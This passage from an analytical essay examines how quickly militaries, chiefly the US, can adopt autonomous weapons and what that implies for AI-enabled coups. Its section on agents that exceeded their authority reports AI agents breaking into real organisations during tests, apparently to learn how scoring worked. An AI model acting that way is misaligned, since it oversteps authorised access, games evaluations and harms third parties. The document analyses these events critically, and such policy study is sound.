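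In Iraq in 2006, an Army task force had already teamed Apache helicopters with a mixture of drones, and it kept changing the equipment and tactics as it learned. The colonel who commanded the brigade said that missions succeeded 80 percent of the time when the helicopters or drones worked alone, and up to 95 percent when they worked together.

In 2014 the U.S. Army began putting Apache attack helicopters and Shadow surveillance drones under one command. It was retiring its old scout helicopters and needed something else to find targets for the Apaches. It picked the Shadow largely because the Army already owned the drones and Apache pilots could take control of them from the cockpit. Infantry brigades had used the Shadow for years as a flying camera and liked it.

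A former Shadow operator told Steckler that aviation units saw the drone as "just a liability". An Apache helicopter could take off quickly and fly through wind and rain that kept the Shadow on the ground. The Apache's crew were already busy, and the drone gave them another set of controls to troubleshoot in flight. Units began to leave their Shadows at home when they deployed for combat, and one company commander said they had more reliable and more lethal aircraft for the job.

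The Army nevertheless kept the programme going until 2025, at a cost of hundreds of millions of dollars. Steckler blames a culture that promotes officers who report success and gives junior leaders no way to say that something doesn't work. The Army named his squadron its top aviation battalion in 2021, partly for its dogged commitment to the pairing. In 2024, months after announcing that it would end the programme, the Army was still publishing papers praising the idea.

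Steckler is the only source here for most of this story, and he has reason to feel strongly about it. Still, his account goes against his own interest by making his squadron's award look rather silly.

Crews rejected the Shadow because it made their work harder. Distrust of autonomy can't explain their decision, since the aircraft is remotely operated. Steckler also describes a warship captain who postponed an AI software update during the fighting with Yemen's Houthis in 2024 because he was unsure about using it in combat. Both cases support the sceptic's view, because they show that the people a new machine is supposed to help can quietly keep it out of use, even after the generals have bought it. But a commander who wants the machines to replace those people has less reason to care whether they like them. He could give the machines to a new unit that has no helicopters to compare them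 with.

### The cost of reorganising

Michael Horowitz, a political scientist who later worked at the Pentagon, sets out his adoption-capacity theory in *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010). He argues that whether a force adopts an innovation depends on how much money the innovation takes and how much the organisation has to change to use it. Even a rich force can fail to adopt an innovation if the change threatens its leaders' careers and habits.

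One of his cases is the aircraft carrier, which was too expensive for most navies. To use it, admirals who had spent their careers with battleships also had to build their tactics around aircraft. Britain pioneered the carrier during the First World War, but from 1918 the new Royal Air Force controlled the navy's aircraft for about two decades. By the Second World War, the American and Japanese navies had pulled ahead.

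The theory suggests that low prices will solve only half the problem of adopting drones. A small drone in Ukraine can cost less than $1,000, so price need not stop anyone from buying one. Learning to use drones can still require new training, units and rules for sharing the airspace with helicopters and artillery. Steckler thinks the American military would have to persuade hundreds of thousands of officers and sergeants that the new technology makes them more effective.

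Jeffrey Ding, also a political scientist, argues that governments pay too much attention to who invents a technology and too little to who spreads it. One of his cases is the United States in the late nineteenth century. Europe led in much of the science, but the United States trained large numbers of mechanical engineers, spread machine tools through its factories, and became the leading industrial power. By the same reasoning, a country could build the first good robot soldier and still be slow to put it into ordinary units.

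Horowitz and Ding write about which states gain power over others, and neither draws a conclusion about coups. Both theories concern the spread of a technology through a whole army or economy, and a coup may not require such wide adoption.

Plummer (2025), in *The Case for Caution*, argues that the Pentagon's "slow and steady" approach to AI may be good policy because it guards against excessive enthusiasm. In the 1950s the US Army reorganised its divisions into five small "battle groups" because it expected to fight with tactical nuclear weapons. The groups were too small for a long conventional fight, and the Army had to undo the change. In the early 2000s it began redesigning its forces around Future Combat Systems, a plan for automated and uncrewed formations. It cancelled the programme after spending tens of billions of dollars on technology that never matured.

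Plummer wants the Pentagon to use AI now for intelligence, logistics and paperwork, but to leave its fighting formations unchanged until the technology is reliable. An official who agrees with him will delay robot soldiers on purpose, which gives some support to the sceptic's premise that armed forces will adopt autonomy slowly. His history supports the sceptic less, because it shows an army twice reorganising itself around machines that didn't work. An army might do the same with robots, and large numbers of badly tested robots could be useful to a coup plotter who needs them for only a day.

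### Steckler's eight barriers

Steckler, a researcher at the AI policy institute GovAI, published his paper with the Carnegie Endowment in August 2026. For each of his eight overlapping barriers, the table gives an example and his view of how a total war against an equal opponent would affect it.

| Barrier | Example from Steckler | What he expects in a total war |
|---|---|---|
| Technical problems | Small drones can't carry the computers and batteries that good autonomy needs | Money and talent help, but the hardest problems may remain |
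| Cultural inertia | The Army treated drones as assistants to its helicopters | Commanders cling to familiar weapons at first, then give way |
| Bureaucratic processes | Two offices shared the purchase of one Replicator drone | Officials move much faster |
| Political obstacles | Congress repeatedly stopped the Air Force from retiring an old surveillance drone | Among the first to fall |
| Industrial challenges | American firms depend on Chinese parts | Output grows, but shortages of key parts remain |
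| Testing and evaluation | The law requires field trials under realistic combat conditions | Trials speed up, but commanders still demand some minimum of safety |
| Integration complexities | Units lack training, doctrine and supplies for autonomous drones | Hard however urgent the war |
| Oversight constraints | Humans must approve the use of force | Some approvals speed up, but commanders keep their authority in the near term |

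Steckler works like a good reporter, drawing on his own Army service and on interviews with people in the Pentagon, the Ukrainian armed forces, the defence industry and universities. His notes cite interviews with seven people, four of them by name, and he also quotes others without identifying them. He doesn't say how he chose his interviewees, and people who agree to talk about military innovation may be unusually frustrated with its pace. He doesn't estimate how many years each barrier adds to adoption.

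The list is still useful to the sceptic, because removing one barrier leaves the others in place. A president can order the Pentagon to skip a review, but mechanics would still need training. Steckler gives the example of the F-16 fighters that Ukraine received during a war for its survival. The United States agreed to the transfer in May 2023, and Ukrainian pilots began training soon afterwards. The first jets arrived in August 2024, but Ukraine needed several more months, and had crashes linked to pilot error, before it could fly them consistently.

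That is a long wait for a country under attack, but it is under two years, and the F-16 is a complicated aircraft. If a war cut the time needed to adopt robot soldiers to a similar length, the barriers that Steckler expects to survive even a total war would delay a coup by only a year or two, which is much less than the sceptic needs.

### The reforms of 2025 and 2026

The obvious objection to this evidence is that the Pentagon has since changed the process. In 2025 it abolished the Joint Capabilities Integration and Development System. It also replaced its programme executive offices, some of which had shared responsibility for the Switchblade, with portfolio acquisition executives, who each control a group of related weapons. In a November 2025 strategy, it promised to put speed first. In the defence act for fiscal 2026, Congress told the secretary of defense to ensure that the system equips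 the forces "expeditiously" and encouraged the Pentagon to buy more commercial products.

These changes address real causes of delay. A portfolio executive could have prevented the confusion over the Switchblade. If executives can move money from a failing drone to a promising one within the same year, that will also address a complaint that David Berger, a former head of the Marine Corps, made at Brookings. He wanted officials to be able to take money from eight companies and give it to the two that were pulling ahead.

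Steckler expects the reforms to create new problems. Each new executive takes over specialised work that several teams used to do, including contracting, airworthiness and cybersecurity. The old requirements review was slow, but companies used it to learn what the military needed, and without it they may be less sure what to build. The Pentagon also lost about 8 percent of its civilian workforce in 2025. Central control does not guarantee speed, either. A single office has run the F-35 fighter programme for three services since 2001, yet the programme has had more than a decade of delays.

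Earlier reforms have a poor record. Steckler quotes an Army history of attempts to fix the system between 1960 and 2009, which found that repeated studies reached the same conclusions and led to only minor improvements. The fast track was itself a reform, but GAO found that its programmes kept starting with immature technology because Pentagon policy did not clearly forbid it.

It is too early to say whether the new reforms will do better. GAO took most of its schedule data from 2025, so its 2026 averages describe weapons that started under the old rules, and the sceptic can't cite them as proof that the reforms have failed. No large weapon yet shows that the reforms have solved the problem either, because even a programme that began the day after the November strategy would be less than a year old in October 2026.

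### Where fielding has become faster

There is good evidence that armed forces adopt some kinds of equipment faster, most clearly software. Kreps notes that Project Maven, the American programme that uses AI to find objects in drone video, went from training its first algorithms to live use in less than a year. She also describes "shadow" adoption, in which units pick up commercial AI tools without waiting for the slow official process. Soldiers did the same with shop-bought GPS receivers in the 1990s.

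Cheap drones are also reaching forces faster. The LUCAS attack drone, for example, went from contract to combat in less than a year. The Pentagon's Drone Dominance programme, a competition for more than $1 billion in contracts, buys first-person-view drones in large batches. Inside Unmanned Systems' *Component Shortages Slow FPV Deliveries From Drone Dominance Gauntlet 1 Winners* reports that companies in the first round had delivered 13,440 drones. That is more than ten times the hundreds of Replicator drones that Allen counted, though these drones are much simpler. Only three of the eleven companies had completed their orders, and most of the others had delivered about half.

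A shortage of parts is probably causing the delay. American law keeps many Chinese components out of military drones, and few other suppliers make motors, batteries and flight controllers in bulk. Steckler quotes a manufacturer who said that building drones in the United States is "literally 100 times more expensive", and adds that American factory workers earn roughly ten times as much as Ukrainian ones. Robot soldiers would need motors and batteries too, so a country that cannot get enough of them for small drones would struggle to build an army of robots.

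Training has also become quicker. An operator of one of the Army's larger drones trains for at least a year before flying real missions. In 2025 the Army opened a three-week course for operators of small drones. Steckler cites soldiers in Ukraine who say that pilots of first-person-view drones need roughly three months to become even minimally effective, so the American course may be too short.

This faster fielding has so far done little to reduce the number of people a commander needs. Maven helps analysts find targets, and a first-person-view drone needs a pilot. Ukraine, which uses far more of these drones than the United States, trained more than 50,000 drone pilots in 2025 and was still recruiting.

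## Reliability and testing of autonomous weapons

Armed forces keep a pilot for each drone partly because they don't trust drones to operate without one. A commander who calls a machine reliable may mean that it does its task correctly, such as finding a tank and ignoring a tractor. The commander may instead mean that it stays within its orders, attacking only authorised targets and stopping when told to.

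A machine can do its task well without staying within its orders, or stay within its orders and do the task badly. A drone that mistakes a tractor for a tank inside its assigned area has stayed within its orders but made an error. A software agent that breaks into another company's computers to get a better test score may be very good at its task, but nobody authorised the break-in. Both failings give an army reason to wait, but engineers can measure how often a drone misidentifies targets much more easily than they can rule out unauthorised actions that nobody foresaw.

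### What a small drone can recognise

To fight without a pilot, a drone has to tell a working vehicle from a burnt-out one, a combatant from a civilian and a friend from an enemy. Steckler reports that vision software recognizes a fixed list of military vehicles reasonably well, although studies suggest that the kind of model drones usually carry is no longer improving much on the leading benchmarks. Systems that combine images with language-based reasoning might judge context better, but most still exist only in simulations and demonstrations.

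A small drone also has to run its software on a small computer and battery. Both Russian and Ukrainian drones have carried Nvidia's Jetson computers, and recent measurements on Jetsons show that recognising a narrow class of objects is no longer the main difficulty. The interceptor drone in *Project SCOUT* (2026) detects and tracks another drone at 48 frames a second, excluding the time the camera takes to deliver each image. *LAF-YOLOv10 with Partial Convolution Backbone, Attention-Guided Feature Pyramid, Auxiliary P2 Head* (2026) describes a detector for small objects seen from the air that runs at 24.3 frames a second on a cheaper Jetson while drawing 11.4 watts. The paper gives 20 frames a second as the usual minimum for a drone flying below 30 km/h. At 100 km/h, a drone running this detector would travel more than a metre between frames.

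Faster detectors exist, but they are less accurate. Two that ran at 37.3 and 41.5 frames a second on the same computer scored 2.9 and 4.4 points lower on mean average precision, a score out of 100 that falls when a detector misses objects or reports ones that aren't there. Power is also a constraint. *A Review of Vision-Based Vehicle Detection for UAV-Based Traffic Monitoring* (2026) found that one model scored only 37.6 on a Jetson limited to 10 watts. A slower model scored 1.4 points higher on a stricter version of the measure, but used nearly twice as much energy per image. These tests used ordinary traffic, whose drivers had no reason to hide.

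Steckler writes that the best detectors on such small devices perform roughly 30 percent worse than their laboratory versions. Adapting a given model to a small computer need not reduce its performance nearly that much. *Towards Practical Precision Agriculture* (2026), which tested fruit detectors on a Jetson, cut the processing time per image from about 29 milliseconds to about 6 by compiling the model for the chip and storing its numbers in 16 bits instead of 32, with almost no loss of accuracy. Using 8 bits lowered accuracy by two to four points and saved hardly any more time. The larger gap Steckler describes probably comes from having to choose a smaller model, so it should narrow as the computers improve.

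Judgment and navigation are hard to fit on a small drone. Reasoning models running on drones take far longer to reach a decision than a battle allows. A drone that navigates by camera gets lost in poor visibility, and extra sensors that might help add weight and use power. Even Waymo's driverless cars, which have room for bulky sensors and big batteries, keep to roads the company has validated and get help from remote operators in the United States and the Philippines when they are stuck.

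Enemies will also try to fool autonomous weapons. A surveillance camera equipped with AI once failed to spot US Marines who had hidden inside cardboard boxes or posed as trees. In Ukraine, both sides put out dummy weapons made of plywood or inflatable material, build fake bunkers and wear cloaks that mask body heat. China is reportedly training soldiers to corrupt an opponent's data and exploit weaknesses in its algorithms.

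Data from real fighting would help, but it is scarce. Waymo's latest dataset covers more than 500,000 hours of driving in the places where its cars will operate, while armies have no comparable data for battlefields they have never seen. In 2024 the manager of an Army project meant to supply trusted AI said that the Army's data was in "pretty tough shape", scattered and unlabelled. More data can also create new faults. When researchers trained autonomous vehicles on crash data, the vehicles learned to swerve so violently that they crashed more often.

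### False alarms and the human check

When targets are rare, most of the alerts from a detector that sounds accurate can be false. In an illustrative example, a system scans 10,000 objects, of which 10 are targets. It detects 90 percent of the targets and wrongly flags 1 percent of everything else, so it flags 9 targets and about 100 objects that are not targets.

| | Targets | Other objects | Total |
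|---|---|---|---|
| Scanned | 10 | 9,990 | 10,000 |
| Flagged | 9 | about 100 | about 109 |

Only about 8 percent of the flagged objects are targets, so a weapon that attacked everything it flagged would hit eleven wrong objects for every right one. Finding the tenth target would raise the share of correct flags only to 9 percent, or 10 out of 110. That share depends mainly on the false-alarm rate, which would have to fall from 1 percent to about 0.09 percent for half the flags to be correct, and to about 1 in 21,000 for 95 percent of them to be correct.

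A human check is a quick remedy. Suppose an analyst spends 30 seconds on each flagged object and judges 95 percent of them correctly. He would finish in under an hour and approve between eight and nine targets and about five objects that aren't targets, so around 63 percent of the objects he approves would be targets. Checking all 10,000 objects would take him 83 hours. The machine already saves nearly all of that time, so a commander would gain little by removing the analyst and would risk many wrong strikes.

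Review by an analyst does not reduce the error rate, though, if he approves whatever appears on his screen. Owen Daniels of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, quoted in Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026), says that service members must recognise when it is wrong to delegate a decision, rather than defaulting to the machine's judgment.

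The value of the analyst's check also depends on where the weapon is used. On a stretch of front that civilians have left, perhaps 500 of 1,000 objects are targets. The same detector would flag 450 of the targets and 5 other objects, so about 99 percent of its flags would be correct, and a commander might reasonably do without the analyst. Armies will therefore probably trust autonomous weapons first at sea, in the air or in emptied battle zones, and last in crowded cities.

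### Fire Scout

Armed forces are supposed to discover such faults through test and evaluation, including the field trials that US law requires. Steckler cites a RAND report that puts testing at 21 percent of development costs for fixed-wing aircraft and 15 percent for guided weapons. His examples of how long testing can take include the MQ-8C Fire Scout, an uncrewed helicopter that flies from small warships to search for targets.

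The Navy wanted Fire Scout urgently and gave Northrop Grumman a $262 million contract in 2012. The aircraft first flew a year later, but the Navy did not clear it for operations until 2019. After a series of accidents in 2020, the Navy grounded the fleet for months, and in 2024 it decided to get rid of the aircraft.

Judging by the test reports, Fire Scout is a weaker example of testing slowing adoption than the dates suggest. The main operational trial ran from April 2018 to March 2019, so it took less than one of the seven years. It consisted of 35 flights and 192 hours of operation, partly at a Maryland airfield and partly aboard a warship. The Navy declared the aircraft ready for first use in June 2019. Three months later DOT&E, the Pentagon office that oversees operational testing, told Congress that Fire Scout was not operationally effective, not operationally suitable and not able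 to survive a cyberattack. The aircraft broke down too often and gave its operators too much work. Its camera performed poorly and its data link was unreliable. The Navy agreed with this assessment but had already put the aircraft into service.

Later trials of the Fire Scout went no better. The Navy began testing a version with a new radar in April 2021, but a fleet-wide pause in flights delayed the work, according to DOT&E's *MQ-8 Fire Scout Unmanned Aircraft System (UAS)*. The 2023 budget already included plans to shrink the fleet. Navy testers stopped in March 2024 before finishing the agreed trials. In *MQ-8C Fire Scout* (2024), DOT&E again judged the aircraft neither effective nor suitable, although the testers had too little data to settle some questions.

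Fire Scout shows that an American weapon can fail its main test and still enter service. Its faults, which the tests documented, caused most of its setbacks. GAO similarly notes that weapon programmes have attributed their delays partly to problems found in testing. If better AI produced machines with fewer faults, much of this delay would disappear even under the same testing rules.

Fire Scout also had human operators throughout, so its trials could not show how long it takes to test a machine that chooses its own targets. That could take longer because testers have to cover far more situations. Biometric Update's *GAO warns federal AI procurement is repeating the same mistakes* reports that federal agencies have struggled to test AI systems because the systems vary so widely. Steckler thinks the right amount of testing depends on the weapon, since a new fighter aircraft may need years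 of it, while soldiers can try out cheap drones in the field and have the software updated quickly.

Shortening tests to save time can leave a weapon unready for combat. The Pentagon's early trials of the Switchblade munition did not prepare it for the heavy jamming in Ukraine, and it performed badly there. Such failures can make soldiers less willing to use the next weapon.

### Fewer testers

The United States has recently reduced its capacity to check new weapons. In the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), a memo dated 27 May, Hegseth limited that office to 30 civilian and 15 military posts and ended its contractor support within a week. He said the changes would save more than $300 million a year.

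Sources differ on the office's size before the order. Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025) gives 94 staff, 82 of them civilians. The posts listed in GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) add up to 89 authorised civilian positions, while Defense News' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) gives 126. By any of these counts, the order removed more than half the civilians. The office had grown back to 45 civilian posts by January 2026.

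The oversight list kept by DOT&E, the Pentagon's weapons-testing office, shrank from 265 programmes to 173 in a year, though some left the list because they had finished testing or been cancelled. In February 2026 the list included only 15 of about 110 projects on the Pentagon's fast track for new weapons. DOT&E staff told the Government Accountability Office (GAO) that they now oversee weapons outside their expertise, and that the military services could use the fast track to avoid certain trials. GAO warned that weapons might reach troops with undocumented faults, but it did not identify any that had.

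The services still run their own trials, and the law still requires them, so the cut reduces the delay from testing but doesn't eliminate it. The cut might even slow adoption eventually. Steckler argues that gutting the Pentagon's testing capacity could discourage soldiers from using new systems, because how widely they use AI will depend on how much they trust it.

GAO looked at AI projects in particular in a report published on 14 October 2026. It surveyed ten officials about ten projects, chosen from more than 300. The ten included tools that identify targets, process surveillance and improve tactical decisions. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* gives the main results:

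- Six officials said that their teams had identified risks in using the project in an operational environment.
- Four said that the project's requirements did not align with the Pentagon's six tenets for responsible AI.
- Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the project after deployment.

Most of the ten projects had taken at least initial steps to follow the tenets, which come from a 2021 memo and are not binding. Ten selected projects can't show how common these problems are among the other 300, and some of the ten were still at an early stage. The six teams that found risks may also have been more careful than the four that reported none. The answers about monitoring are more worrying, because a system that passes its trials can still behave differently later, so it needs to be monitored after testing ends.

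According to Military Times, the office responsible for helping such teams had filled three of its ten posts by February 2026, and 29 of the 64 tasks in the Pentagon's responsible-AI plan were incomplete in April. The Pentagon accepted GAO's recommendations to address the staffing and to give the office's working council a charter. ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Pentagon to Fix Responsible AI Council, Staffing* (2026) notes that GAO presented these changes as ways to field AI faster, since it thinks responsible practices speed adoption. If GAO is right, the Pentagon's neglect of this work could help keep adoption slow.

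### Agents that exceeded their authority

In 2026, the behaviour of AI developers' systems gave armies reason to worry that machines might exceed their orders. In July, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had joined the attack, apparently to learn how the test was scored. According to Anadolu Agency, Anthropic disclosed at the end of July that its models had breached three real organisations during badly configured tests. In September, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved the release of a new model that did not reliably stay within its authorised scope.

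These were language-model agents with computers and network access. A drone's detector is much simpler and can't plan a break-in, though it can mistake a bus for a tank. The incidents are therefore weak evidence about today's drones and better evidence about the capable general-purpose AI that Davidson and colleagues expect to replace soldiers. Advances that make a machine better at judging a battlefield could also give it more ways to exceed its orders.

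It is unclear whether the incidents will slow military use. Delays at the developers would also delay armies that depend on their models. In September 2026, three Democratic senators wrote that "recent events" had made them more concerned that agencies were putting AI adoption ahead of governance, but they did not name the events in the passage quoted by Military Times. Hegseth, however, had said in January that the dangers of moving too slowly "outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment". In the autumn, after the break-ins, he announced a new command for autonomous warfare. Most likely, militaries will be more cautious about giving general-purpose agents access to their networks, but their drone purchases will change little.

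Making autonomous weapons more obedient would not make a coup harder if the plotter is their authorised commander. DOT&E's staff worry about faults that affect whether a weapon is effective, suitable, survivable and lethal, but a robot could meet all four criteria and still follow an unlawful order.

### What a coup would demand of the machines

Sceptics argue that autonomous machines are too unreliable for armies to replace soldiers with them, so coup plotters won't have such machines. One objection is that a coup may demand less of the machines than a war does.

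An army needs weapons that keep working for months against a capable enemy who jams radio links, sets out decoys and shoots back, while a plotter might only need machines to block a bridge, guard a door or frighten a crowd. The streets of his capital are well mapped, and the first units to oppose him may not have brought jammers. False alarms also matter less if he doesn't care whom he hurts. In the base-rate example, false alarms outnumber targets because targets are rare. If he orders his machines to drive everybody out of a square, everybody there is a target, so the machines don't have to tell people apart.

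A coup plotter may accept failures that would end an ordinary weapons programme. If he has 200 machines and a fifth of them break down, he still has 160. He also has less reason than a general to worry about inquiries into civilian deaths, because he expects either to control the courts afterwards or to face a charge of treason anyway.

But a lower reliability standard helps a coup plotter only if he can get the machines. If he plans to take over the army's own weapons, he is limited to those the army has judged fit for war. He can use the lower standard only if he buys the weapons himself, perhaps for a presidential guard or a police force, or if a company supplies him with an unfinished prototype.

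Some tasks in a coup are harder than their wartime equivalents. Distinguishing enemies from allies, for example, is harder because both sides wear the same uniforms and drive the same vehicles. A neutral battalion may also join the government within hours, without any change that a camera could detect.

A mistake by an autonomous battalion could make a coup fail. If Singh is right that soldiers stay out of a coup to avoid bloodshed within the military, a machine that fires on a neutral column gives them a reason to intervene. Killing a child in front of television cameras could have the same effect. A frightened human guard might do either, but his officer is next to him and can order him to lower his rifle.

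Machines that share software can also fail together. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that each of the plotter's 200 machines has a 10 percent chance of failing. If they fail independently, he can expect about 180 to work and is almost certain to have at least 160. If they all depend on the same software update or command link, there may be a 10 percent chance that all of them stop. The government might cause such a failure, since it may know the codes and the supplier. Fire Scout's vulnerability to cyberattack shows that a military can put an insecure machine into service. An army that discovers a shared fault can withdraw and repair its machines, but a plotter has only a few hours and can't hold a realistic rehearsal in the capital without alarming people.

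These dangers might not deter someone already willing to attempt a coup. About half the attempts that Powell and Thyne counted failed. A plotter prepared to take that chance with human troops might accept a one-in-ten risk of a software failure, especially if using machines removed the risk that his soldiers would change sides. A head of government planning an executive coup has more reason to be careful, because he already holds office and can often wait for better machines. Poor reliability is therefore more likely to delay him than an officer who expects to be arrested soon.

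## Rules that require human judgment over force

An autonomous weapon that works reliably still needs official approval before American forces can use it. The main rule is Directive 3000.09, the Defense Department's policy on autonomy in weapon systems, issued in 2012 and reissued in January 2023. A sceptic of near-term AI-enabled coups can cite the directive as a source of delay that better technology wouldn't remove. But it bans no weapon, it doesn't always require a person to approve an attack, and the officials it binds can change it.

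### What the directive requires

The central rule of the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the latest public version, is that designers must let the people who command or operate a weapon exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The department doesn't define "appropriate". Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* cites a 2016 statement in which American diplomats at the United Nations said the vagueness was deliberate, because the right level of judgment depends on where a weapon operates.

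A commander can exercise this judgment well before an attack. He might release a weapon over one stretch of coast for one hour to destroy a certain type of radar, without knowing which radars it will find. The weapon must stay within the time and area he intended or, if it can't, break off the attack or get more input from an operator. Operators also need clear procedures for turning its functions on and off. But the directive's definition of an autonomous weapon includes weapons that no operator supervises, so the rule doesn't require a person to watch every attack.

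The directive covers lethal and non-lethal weapons throughout the department. It leaves out mines, cyber weapons, unarmed vehicles and any system that is not a weapon. Horowitz, the political scientist who developed the adoption-capacity theory and ran the Pentagon's policy office for emerging capabilities in 2023, told reporters that separate policies already governed cyber systems (DefenseScoop, 2023). The directive probably would not cover software that monitors a population or plans troop movements, or a driverless lorry that blocks a road.

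A weapon's class determines how much scrutiny it gets. A semi-autonomous weapon may attack only an individual target or a "specific target group" that an operator has selected. The directive's examples are a particular flight of enemy aircraft, formation of tanks or flotilla of ships. Every tank of a given model would be too broad a group. Just Security gives the example of a brigade that sends a drone swarm after a tank formation spotted 20 minutes earlier. The tanks have scattered to find cover by the time the drones arrive. The definition doesn't settle whether the drones may search for them one by one and attack.

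The same uncertainty could matter in a capital city, where an officer could select "the crowd in this square" as the group and argue that a machine that picks individuals out of it is only semi-autonomous.

A weapon's classification also depends on how the armed forces intend to use it. According to Just Security, Altius drones, made by the American company Anduril, can carry out a whole mission by themselves, but the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still made the final decision to attack. A rule can therefore delay the autonomous use of a weapon without delaying the hardware. A plotter who gained control of such drones might need to change little more than their software and the operators' procedures.

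A weapon that selects its own targets generally needs two senior reviews. Before formal development starts, it needs approval from the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's second-highest-ranking officer. Before units can receive it, the under secretary for policy and the vice chairman must approve it again, this time with the under secretary for acquisition.

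At the first review, these officials check that the design allows for human judgment, keeps attacks within the commander's limits and accounts for risks to anyone or anything that isn't a target. They also check that the developers have a plan for testing the weapon and that lawyers have made a preliminary assessment. At the second, they look at the test results, the operators' training and the final legal review. They also check whether engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly if it behaves in unintended ways. A substantial change to its algorithms, mission, surroundings or targets requires new reviews. An army that wanted to use a battlefield robot against protesters at home would, on paper, have to go through the process again.

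Four uses are exempt from the senior reviews but still need the department's ordinary approvals. The examples below apply the directive's categories to particular weapons.

| Weapon | Senior reviews? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A drone that flies itself into the tank its pilot picked | No | It is semi-autonomous |
| A warship's automatic missile defences, with a crew that can stop them | No | They defend a crewed ship and fire only at equipment |
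| A supervised gun that protects a deployed uncrewed vehicle from drones | No | It fires only at equipment |
| A jammer that picks which radios to jam | No | It does no physical damage and affects only equipment |
| A munition that hunts for radars without supervision | Yes | Nobody supervises it |
| A robot that picks which people to shoot | Yes | Its targets are people |

The exemption for guarding uncrewed vehicles dates from 2023. Zachary Kallenborn, who studies drone warfare, told Breaking Defense that it made an armed robot dog easier to develop. But no exemption covers a machine that chooses which people to attack. A robot soldier that did this would need both reviews even if it fired only rubber bullets. This requirement is the best support for the sceptic's argument in the directive.

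In "cases of urgent military need", any of the four officials who conduct the reviews may ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive them. The directive doesn't define urgency or limit how long a waiver lasts. The waiver covers only the reviews, so the weapon must still meet the human-judgment standard and go through testing. However, the officials no longer have to confirm that it has done so. Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the department for keeping the waivers and the ambiguous terms when it revised the directive.

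Nobody outside the government can tell how much delay the reviews cause. According to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy*, the department has revealed little about how it applies the directive or to which weapons. The sceptic can show that a robot soldier would need two extra approvals, but not that they would add even a month to a programme that already takes eleven years.

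### Is a human always in the loop?

Officials and commentators often describe the policy as stricter than it is. In June 2026 a Pentagon official told Bloomberg that "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions". The directive doesn't guarantee this. When a warship's missile defences are in automatic mode, the crew can intervene but doesn't choose each target, and the directive exempts that use from senior review.

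The official was responding to Bloomberg's discovery that the Pentagon had revised its targeting doctrine in April without announcing it. Bloomberg's report, syndicated by NDTV as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, describes a new chapter on the future of targeting. The chapter predicts a move to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring" and says the speed of war "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". It also warns against relying too heavily on AI without human oversight, and calls for clear ethical guidelines but doesn't supply any. The chapter is a forecast and doesn't authorise any weapon, but it shows that Pentagon planners don't regard the human in the loop as permanent.

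The directive sets out how officials can approve an offensive, fully autonomous weapon, so its text can't show whether they have done so. Horowitz told Breaking Defense in 2023 that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system". Just Security makes a subtler mistake when it argues that, on a natural reading of the directive, the US military does not currently authorise any such weapon.

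### The order to revise the directive

On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. His memorandum, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), is part of his administration's drive to adopt AI faster. He called for removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", but also for reliable, controllable AI that the government uses within the Constitution. He didn't specify whether the human-judgment standard should stay.

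He did specify that AI systems should "respect the chain of command". That would make them harder for a rogue colonel to misuse, but it would not protect against a president, who is at the top of the chain. According to the introduction to Nguyen and Horowitz's assessment for the Council on Foreign Relations, the memorandum makes the military chain of command, rather than outside regulators, accountable for the use of AI. A president plotting a coup would therefore be in charge of all the people responsible for stopping the misuse of AI.

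A week after Trump's order, Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat and former Marine, wrote to Hegseth, worried that a rushed revision could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths, and that adversaries might provoke such accidents to get American forces expelled from bases abroad (Gallego, 2026). He asked what safeguards the new version would contain, whether allies knew about autonomous weapons on their territory, and whether the Pentagon's autonomous warfare group had staff working on civilian harm. He did not ask about the use of these weapons against Americans or their government.

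Others suggested changes to the directive. In CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande propose that the definition of an autonomous weapon include any software that can select targets and direct weapons at them without further human intervention. Although they want the United States to adopt autonomy faster, their definition would require review of the software that could replace a headquarters staff, as well as the drones that staff commands. Just Security calls on the Pentagon to clarify how narrowly an operator must define a target group, and to decide how the directive applies to AI agents that plan and carry out multi-step actions. Neither publication discusses coups, but a clear limit on target groups would make it harder to pass off an attack on a crowd as semi-autonomous.

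The 90 days ended on 3 September 2026, and no revised directive had appeared in public by early December. It is impossible to tell from public evidence whether the Pentagon missed the deadline or kept the new version from the public, as it did with the April targeting doctrine. In January the Department of Defense (2026) renewed its rules on issuing directives, which provide for a classified website as well as a public one. Some members of Congress would probably know about a new version, because the defence act for fiscal 2024 requires the secretary to notify the defence committees within 30 days of changing the directive.

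A memo Hegseth signed on 28 September about counter-drone weapons suggests what a revision might look like. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, legal reviews of these weapons should take no more than 10 days once the lawyers have the information they need. Officials must grant interim approvals where tests point to low or manageable risk, and anyone who rejects a request must sign an explanation. If Hegseth applied the same approach to autonomous weapons, the reviews would remain but cause much less delay.

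### A supplier that set its own limits

Companies can also restrict what an army does with their products. In 2026 the Pentagon wanted Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to be available for "all lawful uses", and Anthropic objected to two of them, mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. It argued that AI was not yet reliable enough for such weapons. Anthropic's limit was stricter than the directive, which allows fully autonomous weapons after review.

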